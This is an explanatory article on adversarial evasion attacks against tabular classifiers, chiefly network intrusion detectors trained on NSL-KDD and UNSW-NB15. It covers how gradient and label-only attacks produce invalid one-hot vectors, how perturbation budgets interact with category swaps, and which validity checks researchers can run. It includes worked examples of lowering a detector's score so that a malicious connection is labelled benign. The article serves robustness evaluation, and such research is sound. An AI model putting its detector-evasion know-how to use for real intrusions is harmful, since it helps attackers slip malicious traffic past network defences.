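# Adversarial examples on one-hot encoded categorical features: when a perturbed vector corresponds to a real input

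## Categorical records, one-hot vectors and adversarial perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most methods for making them come from image recognition, where the input is a grid of pixel intensities and an attacker can shift every pixel slightly without a viewer noticing. Researchers now also attack models that take tabular data as input, whose applications include credit scoring, fraud detection, phishing detection and network intrusion detection. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of such attacks.

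Many fields in a table hold categories. A network connection, for example, uses the TCP, UDP or ICMP protocol, and a model usually receives that choice as a one-hot vector, with a one for the protocol used and zeros for the others. An attack designed for images adds small real numbers to these coordinates, so the result may describe a connection that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP. The model still returns a label, but no real connection could have produced that vector. Anyone who generates adversarial examples for tabular models, or reads a robustness figure based on them, therefore has to ask which vectors correspond to real inputs.

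### Encoding one connection

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and labels it benign or malicious. In many such systems, a feature-extraction tool first summarises each connection as a record with named fields, and a model then classifies the record. The running example is the record of an attack on a web server, cut down to five fields. Its protocol is tcp. Its service, meaning the application at the receiving end, is http. Its flag, a code for how the connection opened and closed, is SF, meaning that it did both normally. Two numerical fields give the duration (2 seconds) and the number of bytes the attacker's machine sent (300).

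To encode the record, an engineer lists each categorical field's possible categories in a fixed order, then writes 1 at the position of the record's category and 0 everywhere else. These coordinates form a one-hot block, and in a real record exactly one coordinate of each block is 1. The engineer min-max scales each numerical field by subtracting its smallest value in the training data and dividing by its range. Suppose durations in the training data run from 0 to 10 seconds and byte counts from 0 to 1,000, and that service and flag have only three categories each.

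| Field | Value | Coordinates | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| protocol | tcp | tcp, udp, icmp | 1, 0, 0 |
| service | http | http, smtp (mail), domain_u (name lookup over UDP) | 1, 0, 0 |
| flag | SF | SF, S0 (no reply), REJ (rejected) | 1, 0, 0 |
| duration | 2 s | one number | 0.2 |
| bytes sent | 300 | one number | 0.3 |

The eleven numbers in the last column form the model's input vector, x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3).

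Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, gives the usual reason for the one-hot blocks: neural networks cannot process categorical data directly. Numbering the categories would be more compact, but it would impose an arbitrary order on them. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If a single column held tcp as 1, udp as 2 and icmp as 3, one weight would have to serve all three protocols, so the contribution of icmp would always be three times that of tcp, with udp exactly halfway between. Three columns give the network three independent weights. However, the columns can hold any three real numbers, while the field has only three possible values.

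### NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15

Research on attacking intrusion detectors often uses two public datasets. NSL-KDD is a version of the KDD Cup 1999 dataset with the same fields but fewer redundant records. It has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, and its attacks fall into four families: denial of service, probing, remote-to-local and user-to-root. UNSW-NB15 comes from a simulated network at the University of New South Wales. It has 175,341 training records, 82,332 test records and nine types of attack.

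One-hot encoding adds many columns to both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. NSL-KDD has 41 raw fields, of which three are categorical (protocol with 3 categories, service with 70 and flag with 11). These three become 84 columns, which with the 38 remaining fields make 122. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) reports 121 columns after encoding, but one of its networks takes 122 inputs. The count depends on preprocessing, and dropping one column that never varies would explain the difference. With either count, about two-thirds of the coordinates open to a gradient attack belong to the three one-hot blocks. In UNSW-NB15, 49 fields become 196 columns.

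NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 have only five collected fields in common, according to Alhajjar and colleagues. The traffic in NSL-KDD dates from 1998, and Merzouk judges that it no longer represents modern networks accurately. UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. The age of the datasets matters a good deal for claims about whether an attacker could evade a detector in use today, but much less for whether an attack respects one-hot blocks, because a protocol field has the same structure in old and new traffic.

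### Perturbations and how to measure them

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one that modifies inputs to a trained model, creating adversarial examples that resemble the originals but change the model's predictions. In intrusion detection, the attacker typically starts from a malicious connection and wants the model to label it benign.

Dyrmishi and colleagues give the common formal definition of an adversarial example, which comes from work on images. Let f be the classifier and x an input with true label y. Then x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The definition restricts only the predicted label and the distance, so a vector that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP can satisfy it.

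Four distances are commonly used. Suppose an attack on the example record lowers the tcp coordinate by 0.1, and raises the udp coordinate by 0.1 and the scaled byte count by 0.2.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates that changed | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √0.06 ≈ 0.245 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one coordinate | 0.2 |

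A budget of 0.2 would thus allow this perturbation under L∞ and forbid it under L2.

For images, these distances stand in for human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use L0, L2 and L∞ this way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they acknowledge that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly. This justification is weaker for tabular data. Alhajjar and colleagues consider it unnecessary to find the smallest perturbation of a traffic record, because people do not easily recognise even large changes in one. A small change can also completely alter a record's meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but may make rejection the right answer.

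For security data, it is better to define distance by the attacker's effort or cost, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) argue in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their detector of malicious PDF files used keyword counts as features, so the L1 distance was the number of keywords the attacker had to add. One-hot coordinates have no such natural unit, because an attacker cannot add a tenth of a protocol to a record.

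### How the standard attacks choose a perturbation

The best-known attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They use the model's gradient, which gives how fast the output (or the training loss) changes with each input coordinate.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)) to the input in a single step. Here J is the loss and θ the model's parameters, so each coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.1, the protocol block of the running record might become (0.9, 0.1, −0.1). The method works because small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate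 moves by more than ε. An encoding that turns 41 fields into 121 columns therefore gives the attack about three times as many coordinates to change.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the total change to ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point within ε of the original input. Both normally work under L∞. DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current point, computes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to keep the L0 distance small. It ranks coordinates by how strongly they favour the desired class, changes the most influential ones, and ranks again. Carlini and Wagner minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a constant c times a function that is zero or negative only when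 the model gives the desired label. They search for the smallest c that works, and have versions for L0, L2 and L∞.

Other attacks need only the model's outputs. Some use its confidence scores, while *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses only the predicted label. The algorithm starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and searches along the line towards the original input until it reaches the decision boundary. It adds many small random vectors to this boundary point, one at a time, and records which of the resulting points the model misclassifies. It then estimates the gradient's direction by averaging the random vectors, with a plus sign for misclassified points and a minus sign for the rest. The algorithm steps in that direction, returns to the boundary, and repeats.

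Assuming label-only access is more realistic than assuming full knowledge of the model for images, but this advantage only partly carries over to one-hot data. Chen and colleagues use random vectors that point in all directions of the input space, so nearly every query contains fractional categories. An attacker who can reach a detector only by sending it traffic could not submit those queries.

### Why pixels tolerate fractions and protocols do not

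None of these attacks, in its standard form, treats a one-hot block as a unit. Image researchers could ignore this problem because images have what NIST calls "the advantage of a continuous domain", although stored images are, strictly, discrete too. Carlini and Wagner model a pixel as a real number between 0 and 1, while a valid image file allows only the 256 whole numbers from 0 to 255. They optimise over real numbers and then round. A pixel at 0.503 corresponds to 128.265 and becomes 128, a change of about a thousandth of the full range. Rounding slightly degraded their adversarial examples, but when they needed to restore the quality, a search that changed one pixel value at a time never failed.

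The binary values of one-hot coordinates are only part of the problem. Pixels in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits are almost binary too, since most are either ink or no ink. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed those pixels by 0.25, which increased a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The perturbed inputs were still images, because a blank pixel raised to 0.25 is pale grey, and people can read a digit on a pale grey background.

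A protocol feature has no valid value between tcp and udp. Rounding (0.9, 0.1, 0) restores the original tcp vector, (1, 0, 0), and removes the perturbation. Rounding (0.4, 0.6, 0) gives udp, a far larger change than the one the attack computed, and Alhajjar and colleagues warn that switching a transmission from TCP to UDP can make it fail. In both cases, the label that the model gave to the fractional vector may not hold for the rounded one.

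### From the vector back to the connection

The feature space consists of the vectors that a model reads, and the problem space consists of the objects from which software computes them, such as traffic, web pages or loan applications. The attacks above operate in feature space, but a real attacker has to deliver an object in problem space. Biggio and colleagues could easily convert a modified vector back into a PDF file, because an attacker can reach a given keyword count by inserting keywords. They allowed only additions because removing embedded content is likely to corrupt the file. They also cautioned that some feature mappings are hard to invert, such as those that use n-gram features, which record short sequences in the data.

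In the running example, mapping a perturbed vector back to a real input takes two steps, first from vector to record and then from record to traffic. An adversarial example can fail in three ways during this process.

A vector is structurally valid, meaning that it decodes to a record, if every coordinate has a permitted type and range and each one-hot block contains exactly one 1. A vector with the protocol block (0.9, 0.1, 0) is invalid, and a program can detect this without using domain knowledge about networks.

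Even when every block is a valid one-hot vector, the record's fields may not be able to occur together. For example, changing the example record's protocol to udp while leaving its service as http keeps every block valid, but web requests in the traffic behind NSL-KDD ran over TCP. A rule that links several fields is called a relation constraint, and writing one requires domain knowledge or careful inspection of the data.

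A vector is realisable if the attacker could produce an actual object that gives that vector after feature extraction. For example, a perturbation might keep the values tcp, http and SF in a connection record and cut the bytes sent from 300 to 40. The new record looks ordinary, and many harmless connections might match it. But if the exploit needs 200 bytes, no version of this attack will yield that record.

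Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly distinguish between structural constraints, dependencies among features, and mutability constraints, which mark the fields an attacker cannot change. Mutability covers only part of the last question, because the attacker in the example can freely increase the byte count but cannot reduce it to 40. Researchers can check their examples only against the rules they have written down, and a vector that satisfies all of them, including the stated limits on the attacker's control, is feasible. If nobody wrote a rule about the size of the exploit, the 40-byte record counts as feasible, even though no attacker could send the connection it describes.

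## Writing down the valid vectors and the distances between them

To test structural validity, a program needs a written rule. For a one-hot block z = (z₁, …, z_k), which encodes a field with k categories, the rule has two parts:

zᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i, and z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k = 1.

A valid one-hot vector contains only zeros and ones, and its entries sum to 1. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) meet only the first condition, and (0.9, 0.1, 0) meets only the second. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in this form for phishing, bank-marketing and census data, and *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to NSL-KDD.

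The numerical fields need their own rules. A byte count is a whole number, so in the running example, where 1,000 bytes scale to 1, the only valid values are multiples of 0.001. A coordinate of 0.3004 would mean 300.4 bytes. The permitted range is partly a convention. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the smallest and largest training values as bounds for its credit-scoring data. Under that convention, a connection that sends 1,500 bytes, encoded as 1.5, would be invalid in the running example, although an attacker could easily send that many bytes.

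Simonetto and colleagues also include these rules in their definition of an adversarial example. They allow a perturbation δ only if its size is at most ε and x + δ satisfies a set of constraints Ω. Of their four types of constraint, structural validity covers the bounds and types of single fields, but not immutable features or relations between fields.

### The corners of a simplex

The three valid protocol vectors are the corners of a triangle in three-dimensional space. For k categories, the valid vectors are the k corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to k − 1 dimensions. If each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 1 but the coordinates must still sum to 1, the allowed vectors fill the simplex. For example, (0.9, 0.1, 0) lies on an edge, a tenth of the way from tcp to udp.

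Standard attacks often leave even the filled-in simplex. FGSM moves each coordinate with a non-zero gradient up or down by ε, so before clipping, a block's sum stays at 1 only if equal numbers of coordinates go up and down. If all the gradients are non-zero, this is impossible for NSL-KDD's three protocol columns or eleven flag columns, because three and eleven are odd. Clipping each coordinate to the interval from 0 to 1 only confines the result to a cube, and five of the protocol cube's eight corners are invalid.

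Invalid corners far outnumber valid ones as the number of columns grows. The protocol, service and flag blocks of NSL-KDD have 3 × 70 × 11 = 2,310 valid settings across their 84 columns. There are 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, binary vectors of that length, so about one in 8 × 10²¹ is valid. Rules between fields reduce the 2,310 further. Even 2,310 settings are few enough that a researcher could try them all by computer, with the numerical fields held fixed.

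### How far apart two categories are

A category swap changes one valid category to another. It lowers one coordinate from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so changing tcp to udp adds (−1, 1, 0) to the vector.

| Blocks swapped | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | √6 ≈ 2.449 | 1 |

One-hot encoding places all categories of a field equally far apart. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses it partly because the arbitrary order of integer codes would distort distances.

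An L∞ budget below 1 is therefore too small to change one category into another, so any non-zero change to a block within that budget produces an invalid vector. The same holds for L2 budgets below 1.414 and L1 budgets below 2.

Common budgets are smaller than this. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) one-hot encodes the categorical features, min-max scales the numerical ones, and tests budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Under L∞, only a budget of 1 is large enough to reach another category. The main comparisons use 0.3 for the L∞ attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) and 1 for the L2 attacks (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), and both are too small to change one valid category into another.

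PGD nevertheless changed about half of the one-hot columns in that benchmark. If it kept to its budget of 0.3, every block it changed became invalid, but the published distances cast some doubt on whether it did. With n columns, the L2 distance can be at most √n times the L∞ distance. The Adult census data has 105 columns after encoding, so a budget of 0.3 permits an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √105 ≈ 3.07. *TabAttackBench* reports an average of 4.42 for PGD against one of the networks, so the budget or the scaling in that run must have differed from the stated settings. The same check works for any paper that gives both an L∞ budget and an L2 distance.

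Raising the budget creates a different problem. On min-max scaled data, an L∞ budget of 1 restricts nothing, because every numerical field can take any value in its training range and every block can take any category. An L2 budget of 1.414 is enough for one category swap, or for moving two numerical fields across their full ranges. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a single L2 budget either severely restricts categorical changes or permits disproportionately large perturbations.

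### When taking the largest coordinate changes the category

Many researchers repair an invalid block by setting its largest coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives the valid vector nearest to the perturbed block in L2 distance. The result can be a new category only if the perturbation budget is large enough.

Suppose the original category is a, and the attack adds δ to the block. The entry for b becomes larger than the entry for a when δ_b > 1 + δ_a, or δ_b − δ_a > 1. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attack can at most raise b by ε and lower a by ε, which closes a gap of 2ε, so it needs ε > 0.5. Under L2, the smallest change that closes the gap splits it equally, with δ_b = 0.5 and δ_a = −0.5, and has length √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.707. Under L1, the absolute values of the two changes must add up to 1. Each threshold is half the corresponding swap distance, since the perturbed block only has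 to pass the midpoint between two corners.

| Distance | Repair restores the original category | Repair can change the category, but the result is outside the budget | A swap fits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 or more |
| L2 | below 0.707 | 0.707 to 1.414 | 1.414 or more |
| L1 | below 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 or more |

(At the lower threshold itself, the two coordinates tie, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties.)

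With the usual L∞ budget of 0.3, repair always returns every block to its original category. If the model still misclassifies the repaired vector, only the changes to the numerical fields can be the cause. With a budget in the middle column of the table, repair can switch a block to a different category and put the vector over the budget. For example, an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.6 might turn the protocol block (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, 0), which repair then turns into (0, 1, 0). The vector is within the budget before repair, but at distance 1 from the original afterwards. A researcher who checks the budget before repair and the label afterwards would record a success that breaks the stated limit. The L2 budget of 1 in TabAttackBench also falls in this middle range.

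Simonetto and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5 on all four of their datasets and describe L2 as suitable for both numerical and categorical features. They also try budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5. If the one-hot columns hold plain zeros and ones, only the budget of 5 allows any category swaps, up to a maximum of twelve. These limits change if the columns are scaled differently.

### What scaling does to a swap

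Min-max scaling leaves a column of zeros and ones unchanged. Standardisation, the other common choice, subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a fraction p of the training records belong to a category, that category's column has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so standardisation turns a change from 0 to 1 into a change of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of training records, p | Change in the standardised column |
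|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | about 10 |
| 0.001 | about 32 |

The smallest possible value is 2, so on standardised data an L∞ budget below 2 is too small to reach any other category. Rare categories are much further away. If 80% of training connections use TCP, 15% UDP and 5% ICMP, the L2 distance is 3.75 from tcp to udp and 5.23 from tcp to icmp, so an L2 budget of 4 would allow the first swap but not the second. This difference comes entirely from the mix of traffic in the training data, not from how hard each change is for an attacker.

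Standardising the columns also changes the repair threshold. An L∞ budget of ε then allows each column to change by up to εs in the original units, where s is the column's standard deviation. After undoing the scaling, the largest coordinate can change from a to b only if ε(s_a + s_b) > 1. Since s is never more than 0.5, this requires a budget above 1. With the traffic mix above, the budget must be about 1.32 to change tcp to udp.

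Ben-Tov and colleagues normalise each coordinate of their simpler networks' inputs after one-hot encoding, so this is a practical concern. A validity check must first undo the scaling. At p = 0.01, standardisation stores 0 as about −0.10 and 1 as about 9.95, so a direct test for zeros and ones would reject every genuine record. The conversion introduces tiny rounding errors, so the test also needs a tolerance, such as one millionth.

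### Encodings that need a different test

Not every pipeline produces full one-hot blocks. The table gives the valid vectors for the protocol field under five encodings.

| Encoding | Valid vectors | Test | L2 distance, tcp to udp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full one-hot block | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | zeros and ones, sum exactly 1 | 1.414 |
| tcp column dropped | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | zeros and ones, sum at most 1 | 1 |
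| All zeros for an unknown protocol | the three one-hot vectors and (0,0,0) | zeros and ones, sum at most 1 | 1.414 |
| Extra column for a missing value | four vectors with one 1 each | zeros and ones, sum exactly 1 over four columns | 1.414 |
| Integer codes, min-max scaled | 0, 0.5, 1 | one of the listed values | 0.5 |

Statisticians often drop one column, the reference category, because the other columns already determine it. If tcp is the reference category, its vector is all zeros, and a test that requires a sum of 1 would reject every TCP connection. Distances also become uneven, because tcp is 1 away from udp while udp is still 1.414 away from icmp.

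If repair chooses the nearest valid vector, an input in the reference category changes category only when some column exceeds 0.5. Much smaller changes to each column can be enough if repair instead recovers the missing coordinate as 1 minus the sum of the others and then takes the largest. In a field with 70 services, an attack can raise all 69 remaining columns by slightly more than 1/70, or about 0.014. The recovered coordinate is then smaller than the others, so repair changes the service.

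All-zero blocks can occur in genuine data. Some encoders produce them for categories that were absent from the training data, and they also appear when an engineer removes the columns of rare categories. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, acknowledge this but count such blocks as invalid because an attack cannot distinguish a true zero from one left by an omitted column. This is reasonable if every category has a column. Otherwise, it would be better to ask whether the attacker could really supply an unlisted category, and to run the validity test on the clean records first, because the test is wrong if many of them fail.

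If the pipeline gives missing values their own column in the block, the usual rule applies with one more category. If it fills them in with the most common category, the encoded vector doesn't show that anything was missing. For some fields, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, mark missing values with a special number outside the legitimate range, so the valid set is an interval plus a single point. If the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the special number is −1, checking only that a value lies between −1 and 1 would wrongly accept −0.5. Nearly a quarter of all values are missing in the paper's intensive-care dataset.

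Mathov and colleagues also encode categories as consecutive integers. This removes the sum rule but makes distances depend on an arbitrary list order. With 70 services scaled to the interval from 0 to 1, neighbouring codes are 1/69 ≈ 0.0145 apart. An L∞ budget of 0.3 then covers the 20 nearest services on either side in the list, whereas it covers none on one-hot columns. The encoding therefore affects how many changes of service a budget allows, yet a paper may mention it only in passing.

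Some networks replace each category with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, as in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023). If an attack perturbs embeddings directly, a valid result has to match one of the stored embeddings.

### Distances for records that mix numbers and categories

The simplest alternative to the usual distances is to count changed fields instead of changed columns. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) sets its budget this way for purely categorical data, so swapping one category for another counts as 1 change rather than 2. Mathov and colleagues prefer L0 for mixed data as well, because differences in scale between features compromise L1, L2 and L∞. L0 is also unaffected by the arbitrary order of their integer codes. However, counting ignores the size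 of a change, so changing the bytes sent from 300 to 301 counts as much as changing them from 300 to 1,000.

Gower's distance, a standard measure for mixed data, accounts for the size of numerical changes. It divides the change in each numerical field by the field's range, assigns each categorical field 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it changed, and averages over all the fields. Two changes to the running record show how much the choice of distance matters. Change A switches the service from http to smtp. Change B raises the duration from 2 to 4 seconds and the bytes from 300 to 500.

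| Distance | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 1.414 | 0.283 |
| Fields changed | 1 | 2 |
| Gower | 0.2 | 0.08 |

A is the smaller change by field count but the larger by every other measure. Gower's distance still counts a category swap as equal to moving a number across its entire range, a convention that isn't based on how networks behave.

Silva and colleagues add a scaled Euclidean distance for numerical fields to a count of changed one-hot columns. Swapping one category for another changes two columns, so it adds 2 to the distance. On intrusion data with two categorical fields, one repaired attack had a median distance of 2.0 and another 4.0, the distances for one swap and two swaps. They give less weight to examples beyond a threshold of 2 for each categorical field plus the absolute medians of the numerical fields.

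An attack can swap every category without exceeding that threshold. The penalty for invalid blocks, as they describe it, applies only to examples already past the threshold. An example whose only change is an invalid protocol block of (0.9, 0.1, 0) has a distance of 2 and would keep its full weight, so this kind of distance cannot replace a separate validity test.

The same is true of the Mahalanobis distance, which He and colleagues use in their 2024 study and TabAttackBench to measure how far a perturbation departs from the data's normal variation. This distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, but a full one-hot block always sums to 1, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, ignores any change that adds the same amount to every column of a block, so it would put (1.1, 0.1, 0.1) at distance zero from (1, 0, 0).

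Ben-Tov and colleagues use two separate measures. For ordered fields (continuous numbers and ranked values), they divide each change by the field's range and take the largest result. They call this "standardized" L∞, although it corresponds to min-max scaling rather than standardisation. They limit it to 1/30, which in the running example would let the byte count change by up to 33. Category swaps affect only the second measure, the number of changed fields, which the attack tries to keep low. Keeping the measures separate avoids having to decide how many bytes equal a change of protocol, and it seems the better default when nobody knows how hard each change really is for the attacker.

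If the costs of individual swaps are known, the distance can use them. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness* gives every categorical field a cost matrix, with one entry for each pair of original and new categories, and adds up the costs across fields. The entries can differ by direction, so moving from http to smtp may cost more than moving back. Counting changed fields is the special case in which every swap costs 1. The matrices can require many entries. The three categorical fields of NSL-KDD have 6, 4,830 and 110 possible swaps, so a complete set needs 4,946 costs, nearly all for the service field.

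## Checking what continuous attacks produce

Under the usual perturbation budgets, FGSM and similar attacks leave fractional values in the one-hot blocks. The model's scores for such blocks can make it look more or less vulnerable than it is, depending on its weights.

### One FGSM step by hand

Suppose a linear detector adds up a maliciousness score and labels a connection malicious if the total is above 0. Its weights are 1.2 for the tcp column, −0.4 for udp and 0.3 for icmp. The running record uses TCP, so its protocol block adds 1.2 to the score. The attacker wants a lower score, so FGSM moves each column by ε against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, this gives

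(1, 0, 0) − 0.1 × (1, −1, 1) = (0.9, 0.1, −0.1).

The new block adds 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−0.4) + (−0.1) × 0.3 = 1.01 to the score, so the score falls by 0.19. Changing tcp to udp would replace 1.2 with −0.4 and lower the score by 1.6, more than eight times as much.

Suppose the record's other fields contribute −0.1, for a total of 1.1. The FGSM step on the protocol block lowers the total only to 0.91, so the detector still catches the connection, but the swap lowers it to −0.5 and the connection gets through. Assuming the attacker's connection can run over UDP, a researcher who tried only FGSM would miss this weakness.

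The error goes the other way in a block with many columns. Suppose 35 of the 70 service columns have a weight of 0.05, including the record's own service, and the other 35 have a weight of −0.05. A change of service can then lower the score by at most 0.1. FGSM moves every column by 0.1, which lowers the score by 70 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.35. Clipping the columns to the interval from 0 to 1 blocks 34 of these moves, but the rest still lower the score by 0.18. If the record's total score is 0.15, FGSM evades the detector with or without clipping, although no real change of service would.

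An unclipped FGSM step lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the block's absolute weights. The best swap lowers it by the difference between the current category's weight and the smallest weight in the block. In the protocol block, FGSM lowers the score less than the best swap unless ε exceeds 1.6/1.9 ≈ 0.84. In the service block, it lowers the score more as soon as ε exceeds 0.1/3.5 ≈ 0.03. At ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore understates how much an attacker can lower the score by changing the protocol and overstates it for the service. In a neural network, the gradient also changes from point to point, so the gradient at tcp may be a poor predictor of the score at udp.

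### Trees that ignore a tenth of a category

A decision tree classifies a record by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the tcp column is above 0.5. This is a natural threshold because it is halfway between 0 and 1, the only values in the training data. With such thresholds, perturbing (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, −0.1) doesn't change the tree's output. Replacing tcp with udp moves two columns across their thresholds and may well change the label.

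Some attacks estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring the model's confidence, but a tree's confidence usually stays constant under small changes. Silva and colleagues ran one such attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), against the tree-based model CatBoost and found no adversarial examples. Constant confidence would explain that result, so it is weak evidence that the model is robust.

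The result depends on where the training software puts the cut. If the cut were at 0.05, a udp value of 0.1 would count as UDP, and a tcp value of 0.9 would still count as TCP. The tree would then process a record with two protocols, a combination that never appeared in its training data.

### Four checks, in order

A program can find structurally invalid vectors with four checks. It should first undo any standardisation and allow a small tolerance for rounding errors.

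1. **Range.** Every coordinate must lie within its permitted interval. The block (0.9, 0.1, −0.1) fails because of the −0.1.
2. **Zeros and ones.** Every one-hot or other binary column must hold 0 or 1. The clipped block (0.9, 0.1, 0) passes the range check and fails here.
3. **One 1 per block.** The blocks (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) pass the first two checks and fail this one.
4. **Decode and re-encode.** The program converts the vector to a record with named fields and proper types, encodes that record again, and compares the two vectors. A scaled byte count of 0.3004, for example, becomes 300 once the program stores it as a whole number, and 300 re-encodes as 0.3, so the comparison fails.

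The comparison in the last check is essential because many decoders choose the largest coordinate, and so turn (0.9, 0.1, 0) into tcp without raising an error. With such a decoder, a researcher who checks only that decoding succeeds replaces an invalid vector with a valid one without noticing. The researcher must also run the re-encoded vector through the model, since its label may differ from the perturbed vector's.

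The second and third checks assume a full one-hot block. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a more general rule, under which a vector is valid only if each group of discrete columns matches a pattern on that group's list of allowed patterns. This also works for blocks with a dropped column or an all-zero code, provided the researcher lists the right patterns. The paper has separate tests for whether the data support such a record and whether anyone could reconstruct the raw event. The data-support test can fail independently of the block structure. For example, He and colleagues found that FGSM examples made from the Adult census data departed visibly from the original distribution.

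The checks should run on each record, because errors can cancel out across a batch. Silva and colleagues describe checks on a whole batch: values must lie between 0 and 1, a block's column averages must sum to 1, and its category counts must match the number of records. They also counted changed columns. Swapping one category for another changes two columns, so if every change is a swap, 1,000 records can have at most 2,000 changes within one block. Batch checks can reveal gross failures, such as the values as high as 247,739 that HopSkipJumpAttack, run without constraints, produced in the one-hot block for a connection's state. But a batch containing the blocks (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) has column averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 1, and two ones for two records, so it passes even though both records are invalid.

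It is best to report the share of examples that fail each check and the share that fail at least one. Counting only the first check each example fails would be misleading, because an unclipped attack could fail the range check on every example, which would hide any problems with its one-hot blocks.

### The Merzouk audits

Merzouk and three co-authors were the first to count such failures in intrusion detection. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020) covered NSL-KDD. Their second audit, published in 2022 and reprinted in Merzouk's thesis, added UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, a dataset recorded in 2017 on a virtual network with simulated users.

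The 2022 audit trained a neural network with two hidden layers on each dataset and perturbed the malicious test records with seven attacks, using the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It switched off clipping to compare the full effect of each attack. Each cell of the table gives, in order, the percentage of the resulting examples with at least one value outside the range found in the test set, the percentage with at least one non-binary value in a binary column, and the percentage with more than one active category in a one-hot block.

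| Attack | NSL-KDD (%) | UNSW-NB15 (%) | CIDDS-001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, DeepFool | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 99.38 / 100 / 0 | 99.55 / 99.97 / 0 | 99.01 / 99.92 / 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 73.70 / 75.46 / 28.26 | 93.15 / 93.38 / 48.83 | 98.97 / 99.82 / 0.22 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 70.27 / 58.01 / 0.24 | 32.77 / 15.19 / 0.02 | 0.43 / 99.74 / 0.48 |
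| JSMA | 0.01 / 31.93 / 31.02 | 6.52 / 68.32 / 68.32 | 0 / 0.67 / 0.67 |

The audit also names a fourth criterion, semantic consistency between fields, but does not count violations of it.

The 100% figures for FGSM follow almost directly from the design. With ε = 0.1 and no clipping, every 0 that moves becomes 0.1 or −0.1, and every 1 that moves becomes 0.9 or 1.1. FGSM moved practically all of the 121 columns in NSL-KDD, and an example could avoid out-of-range one-hot values only if every 0 moved up and every 1 moved down. DeepFool's changes were much smaller, with the largest change in each example averaging 0.05 on NSL-KDD and 0.01 on the other two datasets. It still scored 100% because any deviation counts, however small.

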